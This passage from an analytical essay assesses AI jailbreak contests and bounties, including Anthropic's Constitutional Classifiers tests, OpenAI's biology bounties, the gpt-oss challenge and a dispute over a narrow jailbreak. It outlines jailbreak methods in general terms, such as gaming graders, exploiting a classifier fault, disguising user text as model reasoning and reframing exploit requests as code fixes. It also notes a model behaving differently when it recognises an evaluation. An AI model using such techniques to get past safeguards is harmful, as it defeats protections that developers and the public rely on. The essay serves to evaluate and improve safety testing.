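The companies whose models are under attack pay for much of these competitions. In return for some influence, they also provide access that the organisers couldn't get otherwise. The 2025 contest included several unreleased models, and entrants could attack the models repeatedly without the bans they would have risked on the companies' own sites. Being able to turn off filters was even more useful, because the 2026 contest could then test the models themselves.

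The companies had considerable influence on the 2026 contest. Anthropic proposed it and advised on its design, Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and employees of both companies and of OpenAI co-wrote the paper. Attacks on Anthropic's models then had some of the lowest success rates. There are good reasons to doubt that the organisers favoured sponsors, although the result looks awkward. The British and American institutes gave feedback on the scoring, entrants didn't know whose model they were attacking, and Amazon's models did badly even though Amazon had also helped with the design. Anthropic's models had also done best in 2025.

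The data may give sponsors an advantage in later contests over companies without it, because a company that receives tens of thousands of successful attacks can train its next model to resist them. Such training is one purpose of the competition, and users benefit if it also works against new attacks. But a good result in a later contest may partly reflect familiarity with the Arena's style of attack.

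Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it tests. When it announced that it had raised $40 million, it named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its products (*Latest News*). It offers the Arena to developers as a way to test models before launch (*Test Safety at Scale*). In the results it published in May 2025, the company withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the developers' request, so customers couldn't use those seven results to choose between models. No Google or Amazon model appeared under its own name, although both companies had models in the contest.

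On balance, the access is worth the influence if the organisers name every model and publish the number of attempts and successes for each. The 2026 paper named all 13 models, which was a clear improvement. Private contests are harder to defend as a public safeguard. They can show what a model does without its guardrails, but a nondisclosure agreement may mean that only the company that paid for the contest learns the result.

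## Bounties and public demonstrations with a fixed goal

A developer can test a safeguard by opening one protected system to outsiders and paying them for a defined result, much as software companies pay bounties for reports of security flaws. For AI safeguards, the goal is usually a universal jailbreak, which the rules define as a single method that gets detailed answers to every question on a fixed list.

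Anthropic explained in 2025 why it worries most about universal jailbreaks. It expected someone using a model to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a jailbreak that works on one question helps with only one step. Suppose that a project has N steps and that an attacker gets a detailed answer about each with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance of getting all of them is qᴺ, so with q = 0.6 and ten steps it is

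0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation in *Constitutional Classifiers*, based on their most successful tester, and call it illustrative. It probably overstates how well the safeguards work, because a real attacker can keep trying to get the missing steps from the model or look them up in a textbook.

### Anthropic's invited bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safety classifiers for a model's inputs and outputs. The company trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In 2024 it protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions.

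Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming over two months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, but Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

How close the testers came to a universal jailbreak depends on how their answers are graded. A language model compared each answer with those of a helpful-only model, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high for detail. By that standard, nine reports had passing answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required the full detail of the helpful-only model, no report had passing answers to more than five. A later Anthropic paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions. With that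 definition and the half-detail pass mark, the bounty would have produced at least nine universal jailbreaks instead of none.

The stricter count is probably the better guide. Many of the best reports had exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected points. But testers earned their money once an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to go further.

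Only four reports got past the safeguards on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. Someone might have won if the list had left out the hardest questions.

Testers also had help that an attacker would lack. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could submit a second time after learning which answers had passed. Without that feedback, an attacker who can't judge the chemistry wouldn't know which answers to improve.

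One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier raised a flag. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the fault was in the deployment, not the classifier. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, though a real attacker would still have got the answers.

The prototype's biggest limitation was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it unfit to sell. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the bounty's testers had never attacked this version.

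### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats. The same number of people passed the first level, so the count seems to leave out anyone who never passed a level.

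The contest had no prize until 5 February, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It considered another borderline because its finder had to supply parts of the final answer and adapt the method for some other questions. The other two entrants' jailbreaks didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

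If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no universal jailbreak, as it did after the invited bounty. The late successes may have come from practice, the prize or both.

The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning it properly would have changed 0.26% of all results. Because only four entrants finished, even a few wrong verdicts could have changed the outcome, so the company regraded the submissions of two people who had stopped at the last level.

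The demonstration differed from a real product in two ways that made attacks easier. Entrants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could update them when it found a weakness and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons, so it gave no evidence about biological ones.

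### What thousands of unsuccessful hours are worth

The invited bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/4,720, or one per 1,570 hours. The demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours is within that bound. At that rate, 4,720 hours of testing would still find none about 28% of the time. The two systems were different, so this shows only that finding none is statistically hard to distinguish from finding one over this many hours.

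Anthropic has since run more bounties, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000 for answering eight questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to a system of the older design. Their newest system had none in 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and the chance of seeing none would be

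e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.3

The absence of a universal jailbreak is, on its own, weak evidence that the newest system is stronger. It may well be stronger, though, especially since its testers had sample questions and grading criteria to practise with.

Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to a system that Cunningham and colleagues tested in between, and found no universal jailbreak. But according to a footnote in their paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search defeated Constitutional Classifiers with a universal jailbreak, though the search took months to develop and ran from accounts exempt from bans.

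The hours people spend attacking a system measure how hard it is to break with the methods they tried. They provide little evidence about methods nobody had yet invented, and another thousand hours of the same kind wouldn't change that. The bounties do support the claim that most people with ordinary jailbreaking skills would need a long time to get past these classifiers, and that many would give up. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly against such people, so this is useful to know, but it is far from showing that no universal jailbreak exists.

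### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used the same design in four programmes on biological risks. The first, announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), was for ChatGPT agent.

| Announced or opened | System | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000 |
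| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required a single prompt to work on all ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the single-prompt rule but cut the number of questions from ten to five, which should make the prize easier to win. Other things being equal, an unclaimed prize would be better evidence of safety in 2026 than in 2025, though only for the Codex app.

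Entrants must apply, and those accepted into the current programme must sign a nondisclosure agreement. When OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the prize, it didn't say whether anyone had won an earlier prize. It might have raised the amount to attract better testers because nobody had won, or to get more reports because someone had.

The UK's AISI published a result sooner. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The jailbreak may not have concerned biology, so it doesn't show that the bounty was winnable.

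### The gpt-oss challenge

In August 2025, OpenAI also ran a challenge with no fixed list of questions. Entrants had the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for its own worst-case tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and the prize fund was $500,000. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) notes that the prizes were for vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. Teams could submit up to five, with experiments that others could repeat. The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

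One entry, by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, found that the model could mistake user-supplied text for its own reasoning about policy. Access to the weights let them train a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the roles in a conversation, such as user messages and model reasoning. It classified the planted text as the model's reasoning, which helps explain why the attack worked. Durner, another entrant, reports that the finding also applied to OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. In a later paper that Willison (2026) summarises, Ye, Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell rewrote such text in a different style with the same meaning, and the average success rate of the attack fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers could have measured that drop with queries alone, but the activations gave them a reason to look for it.

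Other entries were about quite different failures. Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes an honourable mention for work on how the model's behaviour changed when it seemed to recognise an evaluation. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, reached the top ten with an entry on failures in agents built on the model.

A biology bounty would have paid for any of this only if it also produced answers to the listed questions. But a fixed goal gives a result that a developer can compare between versions, provided the rules stay the same. The gpt-oss challenge couldn't provide such a result because it had no pass mark, and the number of entries reflects the prize money more than the model's safety.

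The open format also suited an open model, because people who had already downloaded the model needed to know about failures that OpenAI couldn't patch in their copies.

### The dispute over narrow jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced its first results, Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, because a partial one could also reveal a worrying gap. The disagreement over whether partial jailbreaks should count had much larger consequences in June 2026.

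Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

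Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected to recalling a product over it. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the researchers' findings. By her account, Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code, and they then turned its output into test scripts by hand. She considered this normal defensive work.

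Axios reported that Amazon was concerned about "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw and is also used by security teams. Kahn (2026) adds that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy, which matters because easy methods spread quickly. The government's side is harder to assess. CNAS wrote in late June that the severity was still contested and that officials had described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner".

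Anthropic was probably right about how severe this case was, judging by the published evidence. If older models can do the same thing, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Moussouris also got her copy from the company, though she said it wasn't paying her. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

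Whether a jailbreak is universal doesn't determine how serious it is. Anthropic said it concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. But in cybersecurity, a single answer could do great damage if it revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic accepts this in a draft severity scale that it published after the dispute. The scale has five levels, based on four factors: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, however many tasks it works on. One severe output can justify a higher level even if the jailbreak works on few tasks.

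CNAS proposes a similar list but also asks whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or through a long agent task. According to its summary of Fable 5's system card, AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal one. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks could miss, or pay little for, findings like that. In its newer programme for Fable 5, Anthropic invites reports of any potential cyber jailbreak, which suits the field better because one narrow failure may matter.

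### What outsiders learn

A nondisclosure agreement has a purpose in a biology bounty because a working universal jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. But outsiders who know only the prize can't tell whether ten people tried for an afternoon or hundreds tried for months. They also can't tell whether the winning method would work on other companies' models.

A developer could publish much of this without helping attackers. Anthropic published the number of participants and chats in its demonstration, the estimated hours, the grader's error rate and the winners' names, along with general descriptions of what worked. AISI published its scores against the classifiers but withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method. If OpenAI published similar figures for its bounties, including the number of successful reports and how long each took to fix, outsiders could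 judge what an unclaimed $50,000 prize means.
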